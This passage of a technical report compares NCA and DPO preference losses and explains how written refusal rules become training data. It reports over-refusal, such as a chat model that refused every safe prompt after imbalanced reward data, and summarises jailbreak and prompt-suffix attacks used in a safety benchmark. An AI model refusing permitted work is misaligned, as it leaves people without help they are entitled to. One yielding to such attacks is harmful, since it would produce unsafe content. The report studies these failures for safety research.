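Chen and colleagues first used UltraFeedback to train Mistral-7B, an open model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. (Their tables misprint its name as "Mixtral-7B".) NCA and InfoNCA used all four scored responses to each prompt, while standard DPO used the best response and one of the other three at random. They tested the models on MT-bench and on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed comparison model. They also had people compare answers to the MT-bench questions.

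| Training | Responses per prompt | MT-bench | AlpacaEval | Human win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 6.45 | 85.20% | – |
| DPO | 2 | 7.34 | 90.60% | – |
| DPO, best response paired with each of the others | 4 | 7.22 | 91.60% | 58.1% |
| InfoNCA | 4 | 7.63 | 92.35% | 56.9% |
| NCA | 4 | 7.52 | 90.31% | 59.4% |

All four training methods improved on the starting model, and the differences between them were much smaller than that improvement. NCA did better than standard DPO on MT-bench and with human judges, but slightly worse on AlpacaEval.

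NCA's lead over DPO on MT-bench seems to come from training on more responses per prompt. When Chen and colleagues gave NCA two responses per prompt, it scored 7.32, about the same as DPO. With three it scored 7.33, and with four 7.52. When DPO used all four responses, its human win rate also rose, nearly to NCA's level, but its MT-bench score fell. NCA would therefore not gain this benefit from a refusal dataset with one chosen and one rejected response per prompt.

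*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) found a similar benefit from extra responses, also with a Mistral-7B model trained on UltraFeedback. Going from two responses to four raised NCA's score from 27.73 to 28.96 on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and from 43.45 to 45.78 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

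### Reasoning, mathematics and code

NCA's largest reported advantage over DPO comes from UltraInteract, a dataset of paired solutions to reasoning problems. Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8×7B on it. At least for Mistral-7B, they mixed its 220,000 pairs with 340,000 from UltraFeedback, so most of that model's training pairs were not reasoning problems.

| Test | 7B before | 7B DPO | 7B NCA | 8×7B before | 8×7B DPO | 8×7B NCA |
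|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 60.9 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 75.6 | 74.9 | 75.6 |
| LeetCode (code) | 3.3 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 21.1 |
| HumanEval (code) | 28.1 | 31.7 | 26.8 | 61.0 | 47.6 | 62.8 |
| GSM-Plus (school mathematics) | 28.5 | 12.1 | 32.3 | 57.6 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 5.8 | 6.4 | 11.7 | 40.1 | 35.3 | 41.6 |
| TheoremQA (university-level questions) | 7.0 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 25.9 | 26.9 | 26.9 |
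| SVAMP (simple arithmetic) | 26.9 | 34.1 | 65.3 | 85.9 | 67.3 | 86.8 |
| ASDiv (simple arithmetic) | 35.8 | 46.1 | 74.3 | 87.5 | 75.7 | 86.9 |
| Average | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

On the 7B model, NCA raised the average score across the eight tests by 11.2 points, and DPO raised it by 1.0. But 86% of NCA's gain came from SVAMP and ASDiv, two sets of short arithmetic word problems. On the other six tests, NCA raised the average from 22.3 to 24.3, while DPO lowered it to 20.7. NCA also raised the 8×7B model's average on those six tests by about two points.

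Before NCA training, Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned the 8×7B model on UltraInteract's chosen solutions, but not the 7B model. NCA may therefore have taught the 7B model to imitate worked solutions, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning could also have done. They did not compare NCA with supervised fine-tuning on the 7B model. The 8×7B result is better evidence that NCA adds something beyond imitation, but that model gained only 1.6 points.

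NCA lowered three scores in the table. HumanEval fell from 28.1 to 26.8 on the 7B model, a loss of about two of the test's 164 problems. BBH fell by 0.1 on the same model, and ASDiv fell by 0.6 on the 8×7B model. DPO lowered the 8×7B model's scores by much more, with drops of 13.4 points on HumanEval and 18.6 on SVAMP. For a developer who wants to add a new behaviour without losing old ones, this is NCA's most favourable result in the 2024 experiments.

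Chen and colleagues set beta to 0.1 for both losses in this experiment and did not search for a better value. The experiment therefore compares two runs under one set of training settings, and a tuned DPO run might have kept more of its general ability.

### Sensitivity to the settings

Chen and colleagues tested eight betas from 0.0003 to 1 and five alphas on UltraFeedback. Beta affected the MT-bench score more than alpha did. Some DPO runs collapsed, or failed to improve when the model moved far from its starting point. NCA's runs did not fail this way, and its scores varied less across the settings. This agrees with the earlier speech experiment, in which a smaller beta ruined DPO but not NCA. NCA still needs the reference model. In the earlier ablation, removing it left the model with a lower MT-bench score than before training.

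A loss that works across many settings is useful to a developer who can do only a few training runs. It also tends to look better in experiments that try only one setting, so tuning every loss is a fairer way to compare the best results each can reach.

### Comparisons with tuned baselines

Guo and colleagues trained each loss at several betas and reported its best results. Their aim was to promote a loss of their own, PRO, so they had no obvious reason to favour either NCA or DPO. On Mistral-7B, NCA scored higher than the starting model on every test, but its results against DPO were split:

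| Test | Before | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 4.29 | 19.80 | 13.43 |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 8.69 | 18.36 | 17.21 |
| MT-bench | 4.87 | 5.52 | 6.03 |
| IFEval | 2.40 | 19.22 | 26.43 |
| ARC (school science) | 51.54 | 61.77 | 58.62 |
| TruthfulQA | 42.23 | 43.45 | 42.35 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.02 | 32.04 | 32.14 |

Much of DPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 seems to come from longer answers, because adjusting for length shrinks it from 6.4 points to 1.2. NCA led by 7.2 points on IFEval, the closest of these tests to rule-following. But IFEval's instructions cover things like format and length, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model refuses when it should.

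Guo and colleagues also trained Pythia-6.9B, an older open model, on Anthropic-HH, a set of about 170,000 human preference pairs. The model trained with NCA clearly beat the one trained with DPO, and its answers were a more reasonable length. Another language model judged the answers on helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness together, so the DPO model's longer answers counted against it. We can't tell from this combined rating whether either model became safer.

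The broadest comparison favours DPO. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight losses, with at least six betas and four learning rates for each. Four of the losses, including DPO, depend on the gap between the two responses' scores, while the other four, including NCA and APO-zero, score each response separately.

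A 3-billion-parameter Llama model summarized Reddit posts about equally well after training with NCA or DPO. A GPT-4o judge preferred its summaries to the reference ones 91.8% of the time after NCA and 91.2% after DPO. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the same model on UltraFeedback, they also found no clear difference between the two groups of methods.

With Llama 3.1 8B, all four gap-based losses beat all four separate-response losses on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests. DPO reached a win rate of 19.0% and NCA reached 15.1%, up from 2.6% before preference training. Chance alone would rank all four gap-based losses above the other four one time in 70, because there are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four. With Mistral-7B, all four gap-based losses again beat the other four on both ArenaHard and AlpacaEval 2.

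Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested mathematical reasoning with Qwen 2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the gap-based loss functions matched or beat the others. This counts against a general rule that NCA is better for reasoning. It also suggests that DPO's declines in the UltraInteract experiment were not inevitable, though it doesn't refute that result, which came from different models and data.

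This comparison used only paired training data. It is therefore a good guide to ordinary refusal data, but NCA could not benefit from additional scored responses.

### Speech models

The text-to-speech experiments by Vu and colleagues show how much the ranking of losses can change with the model and the data. Besides CosyVoice, they trained the speech model GPT-SoVITS. The chosen speech came either from human recordings or from Qwen3-TTS, a stronger generator. The table gives word error rates on the main test set, with beta at 0.1 and complete recordings or synthetic utterances as the chosen responses.

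| Model and chosen speech | Before | DPO | APO-zero | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, human | 3.87% | 4.59% | 3.73% | 3.76% |
| CosyVoice, synthetic | 3.87% | 3.27% | 3.32% | 3.62% |
| GPT-SoVITS, human | 9.50% | 18.12% | 11.78% | 9.71% |
| GPT-SoVITS, synthetic | 9.50% | 7.54% | 6.73% | 7.20% |

No loss function was best in every case. NCA never did much harm, but it never gave the largest improvement over the starting model. Its worst result was an error rate 0.21 points above the starting model's, compared with 8.62 points for DPO. DPO did better than NCA on CosyVoice with synthetic speech, but it reduced the similarity between the generated voice and the target speaker from 0.731 to 0.712, while NCA left it unchanged.

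After training on synthetic speech, GPT-SoVITS with NCA made fewer errors on the main test set but slightly more on a second one, where its error rate rose from 4.27% to 4.52%. The reverse happened after training on human recordings. These differences are small and again come from single runs.

NCA was also steadier when training continued with new data. In a two-stage experiment with CosyVoice and synthetic speech, the chosen sequences in the first stage began with the stronger generator's tokens and ended with CosyVoice's own continuation. The second stage used complete synthetic sequences as chosen responses and fresh output from the partly trained model as rejected ones. During the second stage, DPO's error rate rose from 3.19% to 4.23%, losing the earlier gain, while NCA's went from 3.48% to 3.49%. Several things changed between the stages, so we can't tell which of them hurt DPO.

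Vu and colleagues attribute the difference in likelihoods to the structure of the losses, but they do not claim that this explains the quality of the speech. NCA also changed the model much less than DPO did. With synthetic speech, the average divergence from the original CosyVoice on the chosen sequences was 0.018 nats per token for NCA and 0.391 for DPO. Vu and colleagues point out that the same beta does not make different losses equally strong, so some of NCA's apparent stability may reflect weaker training.

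### Does staying close to the chosen answers explain the results?

Chen and colleagues attribute NCA's advantage in reasoning to the likelihood of the chosen responses, which rose under NCA and fell under DPO in their training runs, on both paired and scored data. In reasoning data the chosen response is often a correct solution, so making it less likely should hurt performance. They therefore recommend NCA for mathematics and code, where good answers are rare, and suggest that DPO may suit tasks such as summarising or role-play, where many answers are acceptable.

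The paper's example of this is a model that can give only four responses, A, B, C and D. Their rewards are 10, 3, 7 and 0, and their probabilities before training are 40%, 50%, 5% and 5%. The training data contain only the judgement that A is better than B.

| Result of training | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability moves to A | 60% | 30% | 5% | 5% | 7.25 |
| Probability moves to C | 20% | 10% | 65% | 5% | 6.85 |
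| Probability moves to D | 20% | 10% | 5% | 65% | 2.65 |

A is twice as likely as B in every row, so the DPO loss is the same for all three. At a beta of 1, the NCA loss is 1.20 in the first row and 1.39 in the other two, which is no improvement on its starting value. NCA therefore favours the first result. It doesn't distinguish the second from the third, because C and D are not in the data. If C were the best response, the freedom DPO leaves could even help.

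Chen and colleagues also print sample answers to four selected prompts, which can illustrate the explanation but are not enough to establish it. One prompt asks for X in the equation X² + 3 = 12. The chosen response gives both solutions, and the rejected response declines to solve the equation. The model trained with NCA also gave both solutions, while the model trained with DPO gave only 3.

The experiments don't isolate likelihood as the cause, because switching from DPO to NCA changes several things at once, including how far the model moves from the reference model. On UltraFeedback, that divergence was 0.39 for NCA and 0.53 for DPO. Chen and colleagues did not run a more direct test, which would keep the DPO loss, add a term that stops the likelihood of the chosen responses from falling, and check whether the reasoning scores recover.

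The speech results show that making the chosen responses more likely isn't enough to improve a model. When GPT-SoVITS trained on human recordings with APO-zero, the recordings became more likely by 0.138 nats per token, yet the word error rate rose from 9.50% to 11.78%. In the CosyVoice run described earlier, DPO improved the model even though the chosen responses became less likely. The quality of the chosen responses may explain part of this, since raising the likelihood of a response helps little if it is no better than what the model already produces. Human recordings lost most of their advantage in intelligibility when Vu and colleagues converted them into CosyVoice's tokens, while the synthetic speech kept its advantage.

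Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesize that a loss that scores responses separately, rather than comparing them, can use some of the model's capacity to push the scores of both responses to a prompt up or down together, which doesn't improve its ranking of them. They expect this to matter mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and too little on very hard ones for either kind of loss to do well. The hypothesis fits their results, and they support it with small controlled experiments. It applies only partly to NCA, which stops pushing up the score of a chosen response when its implicit reward reaches ln 2.

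## How is a written rule turned into training data for it?

A developer turns a rule into training data by collecting prompts to which the rule applies, obtaining at least two responses to each, and labeling how well each response follows the rule. The NCA loss uses only the responses' probabilities and labels, not the text of the rule, so the prompts, responses and labels must cover everything the rule requires. The published examples below come from projects that used other training methods, but much of their data would also work for NCA.

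### Three prompts for one rule

Suppose a specification says a model should give general facts about medicines but not work out a dose for a particular person. The dataset needs prompts that the model should decline, harmless prompts that resemble them, and prompts that call for a partial answer.

| What the model should do | Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | I weigh 52 kilos and my back hurts. How much ibuprofen should I take? | I can't work out a dose for you. A pharmacist can tell you what is safe in your case. | At your weight, take two tablets every six hours. |
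| Answer | Why do ibuprofen packets state a maximum daily dose? | Larger amounts raise the risk of stomach bleeding and kidney damage. | I'm sorry, but I can't discuss doses. Please ask a doctor. |
| Answer in part | What does ibuprofen do, and how much should I give my six-year-old? | It reduces pain, fever and inflammation. I can't work out a dose for your child, but a pharmacist can. | It reduces pain, fever and inflammation. Give your child two teaspoons every six hours. |

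A model could fit the first pair by refusing every question that mentions a dose. The pair with the harmless lookalike discourages this because its rejected response is a refusal.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened at OpenAI when a dataset had too few rejected refusals. Annotators rated four responses to each prompt from 1 to 7, and the team trained a reward model on these ratings. Only a third of the safe prompts had a refusal among their low-rated responses, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. A chat model trained with that reward model refused every safe prompt in the evaluation set, although safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The team then replaced a weaker response to every safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50, and the next model no longer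 refused everything. NCA needs no separate reward model, but it learns from the same kind of labels, so the same imbalance is a risk.

Instead of giving the partial answer, the model may give the dose or refuse the whole question. The pair in the table penalises only giving the dose. A developer whose data consists only of pairs therefore needs another pair, with the same chosen response and a blanket refusal as the rejected response.

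In that example, the two responses also share their first sentence and differ only where the rule applies, which makes it clear what the label is about. The *Digital Pantheon* (2026) project, which simulates political negotiations, used a similar approach to turn party manifestos into training data. For each policy in a passage, a language model wrote a question that a citizen might ask, a chosen answer that restated the policy, and a rejected answer that took an opposing or non-committal position. Both answers are well written, so the model can't learn to prefer the chosen one just for its fluency. Each pair can be traced to its passage. A safety team that kept such records could find and replace the affected pairs whenever a rule changed.

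Razin and colleagues, however, linked closely matched pairs to a falling likelihood of the chosen response under DPO, and NCA resists this fall only once it has begun. Developers should therefore watch the chosen response's implicit reward most closely for pairs that use partial answers.

### Who should write the refusals

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two sources of chosen refusals for DPO. In the first version, people wrote the refusals, and the rejected response was the model's ordinary answer. In the second, the model wrote the refusals itself after a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) told it to refuse. The human refusals were improbable under the model, and training on them inflated its refusal rate and made it forget other abilities. Training on the model's own refusals taught it to decline unsafe requests without these side effects.

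Using NCA is a further reason to favour refusals that the model might plausibly write. With the limit of 6.9 nats at a beta of 0.1, the log-probability of a human-written refusal that starts at −60 would stop rising at about −53, so the model would still almost never produce it. Refusals from the model itself also come closer to meeting the assumption in NCA's derivation that the reference model supplies the responses. They don't meet it exactly, because the model wrote them under an extra instruction that isn't in the training prompt.

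### Scoring four responses

When a judge scores the responses, one set can cover both ways of getting the partial answer wrong. Suppose the judge scores four answers to the question about the six-year-old, and the developer sets alpha to 2.

| Response | Score | Weight | Target implicit reward | Change in log-probability at a beta of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the drug, declines to give a dose, suggests a pharmacist | 9 | 0.696 | 1.02 | +10.2 |
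| Explains the drug and declines to give a dose, but suggests no one to ask | 7 | 0.256 | 0.02 | +0.2 |
| Refuses the whole question | 3 | 0.035 | −1.98 | −19.8 |
| Explains the drug and gives a dose | 1 | 0.013 | −2.98 | −29.8 |

To get the weights, NCA divides each score by alpha and takes the exponential, which gives 90.0, 33.1, 4.5 and 1.6. Each answer's weight is its share of the sum, 129.3, so the first answer's weight is 90.0 / 129.3, or 0.696. The target is the logarithm of four times the weight. The second answer has just over a quarter of the weight, so its target is almost zero and training should leave it about as likely as before. The blanket refusal and the dose should both become much less likely, especially the dose.

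With alpha near zero, as in Chen and colleagues' default setting, NCA makes only the first answer more likely and initially pushes the other three down equally hard. So at that stage it treats an acceptable answer that lacks a referral the same as one that gives a child's dose.

Graded labels suit a rule that responses can satisfy to different degrees, as long as a lower score always means a worse response under that rule. If a rule has only one acceptable outcome, such as never revealing a password, a developer loses little by using preference pairs instead.

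### When scores blur a rule

A score for general quality can contradict the rule. Suppose the judge rates answers to the back-pain question mainly on how well they read. A careful refusal gets 9, a fluent answer that breaks the rule by giving a personal dose gets 7, a clumsy refusal gets 3, and nonsense gets 1. With these scores, the same as before, NCA's target at an alpha of 2 keeps the violation at its old likelihood and makes the clumsy refusal about 20 nats less likely. An alpha near zero would at least make the violation less likely. But if the set lacked the careful refusal, the violation would have the highest score and become more likely at any alpha.

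Mu and colleagues saw a similar problem in a reward model trained only on helpfulness ratings. For prompts that called for a refusal, it did not separate ideal refusals from badly worded ones or from forbidden content. Under their annotation rule, a short apology with a statement of inability earned 7 points, each fault, such as judgmental language, took off one point, and any forbidden content reduced the score to 1. A refusal with fewer than six faults therefore scored above any response with forbidden content.

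They also had a language model grade responses by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response contained an apology, because models answered these more accurately than they rated whole responses against a long policy. The largest grader answered 93.6% of the questions correctly on average, and the smallest 43.8%.

To fit their reward function, Mu and colleagues generated four responses to each prompt. For a prompt that called for refusal, these could be one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the forbidden content. Mu and colleagues used these sets for reinforcement learning, but NCA could use them directly.

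A developer who used NCA with numerical scores would have to choose alpha to fit their scale. For example, four responses might score 7, 6, 4 and 1, and one of them might be a refusal whose only fault is that it is slightly judgmental. An alpha of 2 gives that refusal a target of 0.26, so NCA would make it more likely. An alpha of 1 gives it a target of 0.04, and its likelihood would stay about the same.

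NCA also uses only the differences between the scores within a set. If all four responses break the rule and get a score of 1, every weight is 0.25 and every target is zero, so the loss does not make the violations less likely. If one violation gets a 3 because it is less bad than the rest, its target at an alpha of 2 is 0.64, and training makes it more likely. Every set therefore needs at least one response that follows the rule.

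### Two datasets built from written categories

Developers can use existing safety pairs. The main study of NCA for refusal did this when it trained the language model Falcon 11B on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Developers can also start from written categories or policies, as in CoCoNot and MSR-Align, but neither is known to have been used with NCA.

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released CoCoNot, short for "contextually, comply not", in 2024. Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024) argues that a model should avoid answering many requests directly even when they are safe, and describes what it should do instead.

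| Category | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | When did George Orwell write "Tom Sawyer"? | Correct the false premise, or ask for missing details |
| Unsupported | A question about events after the model's training data ends | State the limitation, then decline or answer in part |
| Indeterminate | What's the best country? | Say that there is no single answer, and perhaps summarise several views |
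| Humanizing | What's it like for you being human? | Depends on the product, since a role-playing model may play along |
| Unsafe | A request for dangerous misinformation | Decline |

"I can't help with that" would be a poor response to the question about Orwell. If a developer used the same stock refusal as the chosen response in every category, the model would learn to refuse where it should correct the user or ask a question. For the same reason, a label such as "refuse" is too coarse for a specification with conditions.

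Ai2 took some of the requests from existing datasets and generated others with GPT models. The training requests came with suitable responses, and people checked the evaluation set. Ai2 then added a contrastive set of harmless requests that resemble ones a model should refuse, such as "How to break into the car detailing business?", to study and reduce over-refusal. After supervised fine-tuning of Tulu-2 7B, an open model, preference tuning on the contrastive data reduced over-refusal further. Ai2 does not name the preference-tuning loss in its announcement.

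Ai2 also tested whether a system prompt telling models not to comply with such requests could replace training. The prompt helped most with the unsafe and humanizing categories. Results in the other categories were mixed, and compliance sometimes increased.

In *MSR-Align*, a paper on vision-language models, Xia, Jiang and colleagues (2025) connect answers more closely to a written policy. They divided risky requests into 20 categories and wrote a policy document for each, with an objective, a list of rules and typical refusals. They then gave a vision-language model an image, a request and the relevant policy, and required it to identify what mattered in the image, cite a rule and explain its decision before answering. In one example, the request is to describe everything about a person in a street photograph. The model notes that the person is in a public place, cites a privacy rule against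 unsolicited profiling, and declines.

GPT-4o scored each sample on whether the answer was safe, the rule was relevant, the references to the image were accurate and the text was fluent. Xia and colleagues kept only samples with full marks, then removed some from the most common categories. The paper gives the dataset's size as 1,000 samples in one place and 11,930 in another.

The paper uses the samples for supervised fine-tuning, which needs no rejected responses. To adapt the method to NCA, a developer could generate several answers per request and keep the low-scoring ones with their scores. The developer would also need to add harmless requests that resemble ones the model should refuse, because the paper describes no equivalent of CoCoNot's contrastive set.

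### What the loss cannot supply

A rule rarely covers every case. The medication rule forbids working out a dose for a person, but it doesn't mention pets. If the data contain no question about a dog's dose, NCA doesn't directly train the model to answer one in a particular way, and its answer depends on how it generalises from the other examples.

In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) counted such gaps in eight rules they wrote to sort responses into five verdicts, from helpful compliance to harmful compliance. The inputs are the prompt's topic and nine yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the user asks for steps to follow and whether the response is a refusal, though the rules ignore one of the nine. A program checked all 5,120 combinations of these inputs and found that no rule applied to 476 of them and that no two rules could give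 conflicting verdicts on the same combination. The number of gaps is a poor measure of how often real requests fall outside the rules, since only 5 of 481 pairs in the actual data contained a response that no rule covered.

Labels can also be inconsistent. Lyu and Rahmani labelled 443 pairs in two ways. First, the language model Llama 3.3 70B identified the attributes and the rules determined the verdict. Then the same model read descriptions of the rules and chose the verdict directly, which reversed 93 of the preferences (21%). They used DPO to train a separate copy of Gemma 4 12B, an open model, on each set of labels. The model trained on the rule-based labels had a refusal rate 5.1 percentage points lower on harmless lookalikes, with no detectable difference on toxic prompts. This shows that labels can change over-refusal even when the loss and the responses stay the same. It doesn't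 show that rule-based labels are better in general, because a simple pattern detector counted the refusals and the rule-based method had helped select the pairs.

NCA treats mistaken labels the same as correct ones. Suppose annotators label the same pair many times and reverse 21% of the labels. They have unintentionally created a soft label, because the average loss has the same targets as it would for a graded label with weights of 0.79 and 0.21. The target for the better response drops from 0.69 to $\ln(2\times0.79)=0.46$, and the worse response, which had no lower limit, gets a target of −0.87.

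Consistent labels can still be wrong. In a comparison with human annotators on 182 prompts, Llama wrongly marked 43 as requests for steps and missed no actual requests. On a sensitive topic, this mistake can make the rules call for refusing a general question. The rules were also too coarse for partial answers and would mislabel some of them every time. If a user asked for a method or steps on a sensitive topic, the rules counted any informative response that wasn't a refusal as harmful compliance, even if it offered only a safe alternative.

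A label also doesn't show why one response is better. In the back-pain example, the chosen response obeys the rule, but it also mentions a pharmacist and contains no numbers. The model could learn to prefer either feature. In a similar case, Mu and colleagues found that some human annotators favoured responses about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help people elsewhere. A developer can use varied examples to separate the rule from such features, but only from features the developer has thought of.

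MSR-Align puts the reason for a decision in the response. Training on such responses with NCA would make both the explanation and the decision more likely, but the loss would not measure whether the decision followed from the explanation. The explanation would also take up most of the response. Because NCA limits the gain for the response as a whole, the probability of the few words that state the decision might change very little.

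In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) do the reverse, turning a short instruction and a small set of preference judgements into a written specification. A model receives the specification as a prompt, and its parameters don't change. In specialised fields, the resulting answers were often better than those of models trained with DPO. A developer could also use the method to check pairs before training with NCA. If the specification recovered from the medication pairs included "always mention a pharmacist" but left out personal doses, the pairs would need more work.

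## What happened when it was used to teach refusal?

NCA made an 11-billion-parameter language model far less likely to give harmful answers, but DPO and most of the other losses tested reduced harmful answers further. In a second experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model learned to refuse harmful requests better with DPO than with NCA. Neither experiment reported how often the NCA-trained model refused harmless requests. No other known experiment has trained a model with NCA specifically for safety.

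### Eleven losses on one model

Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, asked whether preference training alone could make a model safe. They used Falcon 11B Instruct as both the starting point and the reference model. Their employer, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, develops the Falcon models, and this one is a version of Falcon 11B fine-tuned on general conversations. It answered many dangerous requests, so it had much more to learn than the models in Razin and colleagues' DPO experiment, which already refused most of the time.

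The training data were 47,077 pairs of responses that Alami and colleagues filtered from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of prompts with safety labels. The chosen response in each pair is the less harmful one, which can be a refusal, a warning or harmless advice. The experiment therefore taught the model to refuse only where the chosen response was a refusal.

They trained one model with each of eleven losses (they write "ten" in one place but report results for eleven) and put "Safe-" before each name. The prefix refers only to the training data. Safe-NCA is pairwise NCA trained on safety pairs, and Safe-DPO is ordinary DPO trained on the same pairs. SafeDPO, without the hyphen, is a different loss that other researchers designed for safety data.

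Three of the other losses matter for the comparison:

- Robust DPO (rDPO) assumes that annotators reversed a certain share of the labels and corrects the DPO loss for it.
- IPO pulls the gap between the chosen and rejected responses towards a fixed value, while DPO always rewards a wider gap.
- SPPO gives each response its own target. The log-probability of the chosen response should rise by 0.5/β, and that of the rejected response should fall by the same amount.

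The safety test was ALERT, a benchmark of about 45,000 prompts in six categories of risk. About 14,000 are plain requests. The other 31,000 are adversarial, designed to get around a model's safety training by adding misleading text at the start or end of a request, altering its words, or including instructions to ignore the model's rules. Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier from Meta, classified every response as safe or unsafe. The safety score is the share of safe responses to plain prompts, and the attack success rate is the share of unsafe responses to adversarial prompts.

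Alami and colleagues also ran six general benchmarks. The two that are new here are MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories, and MMLU-Pro, which has difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The last row of the table is the plain average of the six scores. The paper does not give this average.

| Measure | Instruct | Safe-NCA | Safe-DPO | Safe-rDPO | Safe-IPO | Safe-SPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
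| Safety score | 64.42% | 97.97% | 99.30% | 99.86% | 99.87% | 95.13% |
| Attack success rate | 45.60% | 3.47% | 1.04% | 0.06% | 0.07% | 8.22% |
| IFEval | 38.7 | 37.1 | 37.3 | 38.7 | 27.4 | 38.0 |
| BBH | 42.6 | 43.5 | 42.8 | 41.4 | 41.2 | 43.5 |
| GPQA | 28.6 | 29.0 | 29.3 | 30.0 | 29.6 | 28.2 |
| MATH | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| MuSR | 42.5 | 44.1 | 40.0 | 42.7 | 39.4 | 43.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.3 | 26.2 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.1 | 25.9 |
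| Average of the six | 29.8 | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.9 | 27.4 | 29.9 |

Training with NCA cut the share of unsafe responses to plain prompts from 36% to 2%, and the success rate of attacks from almost half to about 3%. But eight of the other ten losses did better on both measures. Only SPPO and ORPO did worse. ORPO, which uses no reference model, raised the safety score by just two points.

The paper's headline result is a rise in overall safety from 57.64% to 99.90%, counting plain and adversarial prompts together. The 99.90% comes from the safest models, not from Safe-NCA, which scores about 97.0% by the same calculation.

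Safe-NCA still scored better than all ten outside models that Alami and colleagues tested. Among those ten, Gemma 2 9B had the highest safety score, 95.3%, and GPT-3.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 8.14%. All ten are now old, and they are general-purpose models, whereas Falcon had just been trained on tens of thousands of safety pairs.

### Where the harmful answers remained

The next table gives the share of responses that Llama Guard classified as unsafe. The first six rows cover plain prompts, and the last four cover adversarial ones.

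| Type of prompt | Instruct | Safe-NCA | Safe-DPO | Safe-rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech and discrimination | 15.67% | 0.29% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 15.73% | 0.36% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 33.44% | 1.31% | 1.56% | 0.25% |
| Criminal planning | 52.59% | 4.04% | 0.95% | 0.18% |
| Sexual content | 26.85% | 1.11% | 0.66% | 0.33% |
| Drugs and other controlled substances | 42.55% | 1.66% | 0.97% | 0.16% |
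| Text added at the end | 46.51% | 5.92% | 0.70% | 0.10% |
| Text added at the start | 50.48% | 1.33% | 0.11% | 0.00% |
| Altered words | 30.08% | 1.58% | 0.51% | 0.15% |
| Jailbreaking (telling the model to ignore its rules) | 61.49% | 5.82% | 3.05% | 0.01% |

Among the plain prompts, Safe-NCA did worst on criminal planning, which was also the starting model's weakest category. It did slightly better than Safe-DPO on weapons and worse everywhere else. The widest gap between them was on attacks that add text to the end of a request, which worked more than eight times as often against Safe-NCA as against Safe-DPO.

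The choice of prompts can't explain gaps of this size. With 31,000 adversarial prompts, a rate of 3.47% has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points if the prompts are independent. It is less certain how much the results would change if someone repeated the training, because Alami and colleagues trained only one model per loss and report no error bars.

They also ran a toxicity test in which each model wrote 25 responses to every prompt. In some runs, a system prompt told the model to be toxic. Every safety-trained model produced less toxic text than the starting model. They name Safe-IPO and Safe-rDPO as the best on this test and Safe-SPPO as the worst.

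### Did NCA give the best balance?

Alami and colleagues call Safe-NCA "an optimal method for balancing safety and performance". They do not define balance or say how much general ability a point of safety is worth. The claim appears to rest on the general benchmarks, where Safe-NCA did better than the starting model on five of six. (Their text says three.)

NCA's average general-ability score of 30.2 is the highest among the losses that made the model much safer, but robust DPO scores 29.9 and its model is much safer than NCA's. On about 31,000 adversarial prompts, Safe-NCA gave roughly 1,080 unsafe responses and Safe-rDPO gave about 19. On the plain prompts, the numbers are about 280 and 20. A developer who chose NCA over robust DPO would be accepting more than 50 times as many successful attacks for slightly higher general ability.

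Among the losses that greatly improved safety, none had a higher average than NCA or a lower attack success rate than robust DPO, so those two are the reasonable choices. Ordinary DPO was less safe than robust DPO and had a lower average. IPO's safety score was 0.01 points above robust DPO's, a difference of one or two prompts, but its average was 2.5 points lower. SPPO was less safe than NCA and had a slightly lower average.

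NCA's lead in general ability also depends on small changes in individual tests. Compared with the starting model, it gained 1.6 points on MuSR, 0.9 on both BBH and MMLU-Pro, 0.4 on GPQA and 0.3 on MATH, and lost 1.6 on IFEval. The other safety-trained models in the table also gained on MMLU-Pro, so that gain isn't specific to NCA. A second run could easily reverse a 0.4-point difference in the average. It is safer to conclude that neither NCA nor robust DPO measurably harmed general ability in this experiment, except that robust DPO did worse in mathematics.

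### The cost in mathematics

Alami and colleagues conclude that safety training reduced general ability, "particularly in mathematical tasks". Their evidence is the model's score on MATH, which was only 1.2% before the training. They don't give the number of problems, but the smallest score above zero, 0.07%, presumably represents one correct answer, which implies that the test had roughly 1,250 to 1,550 problems.

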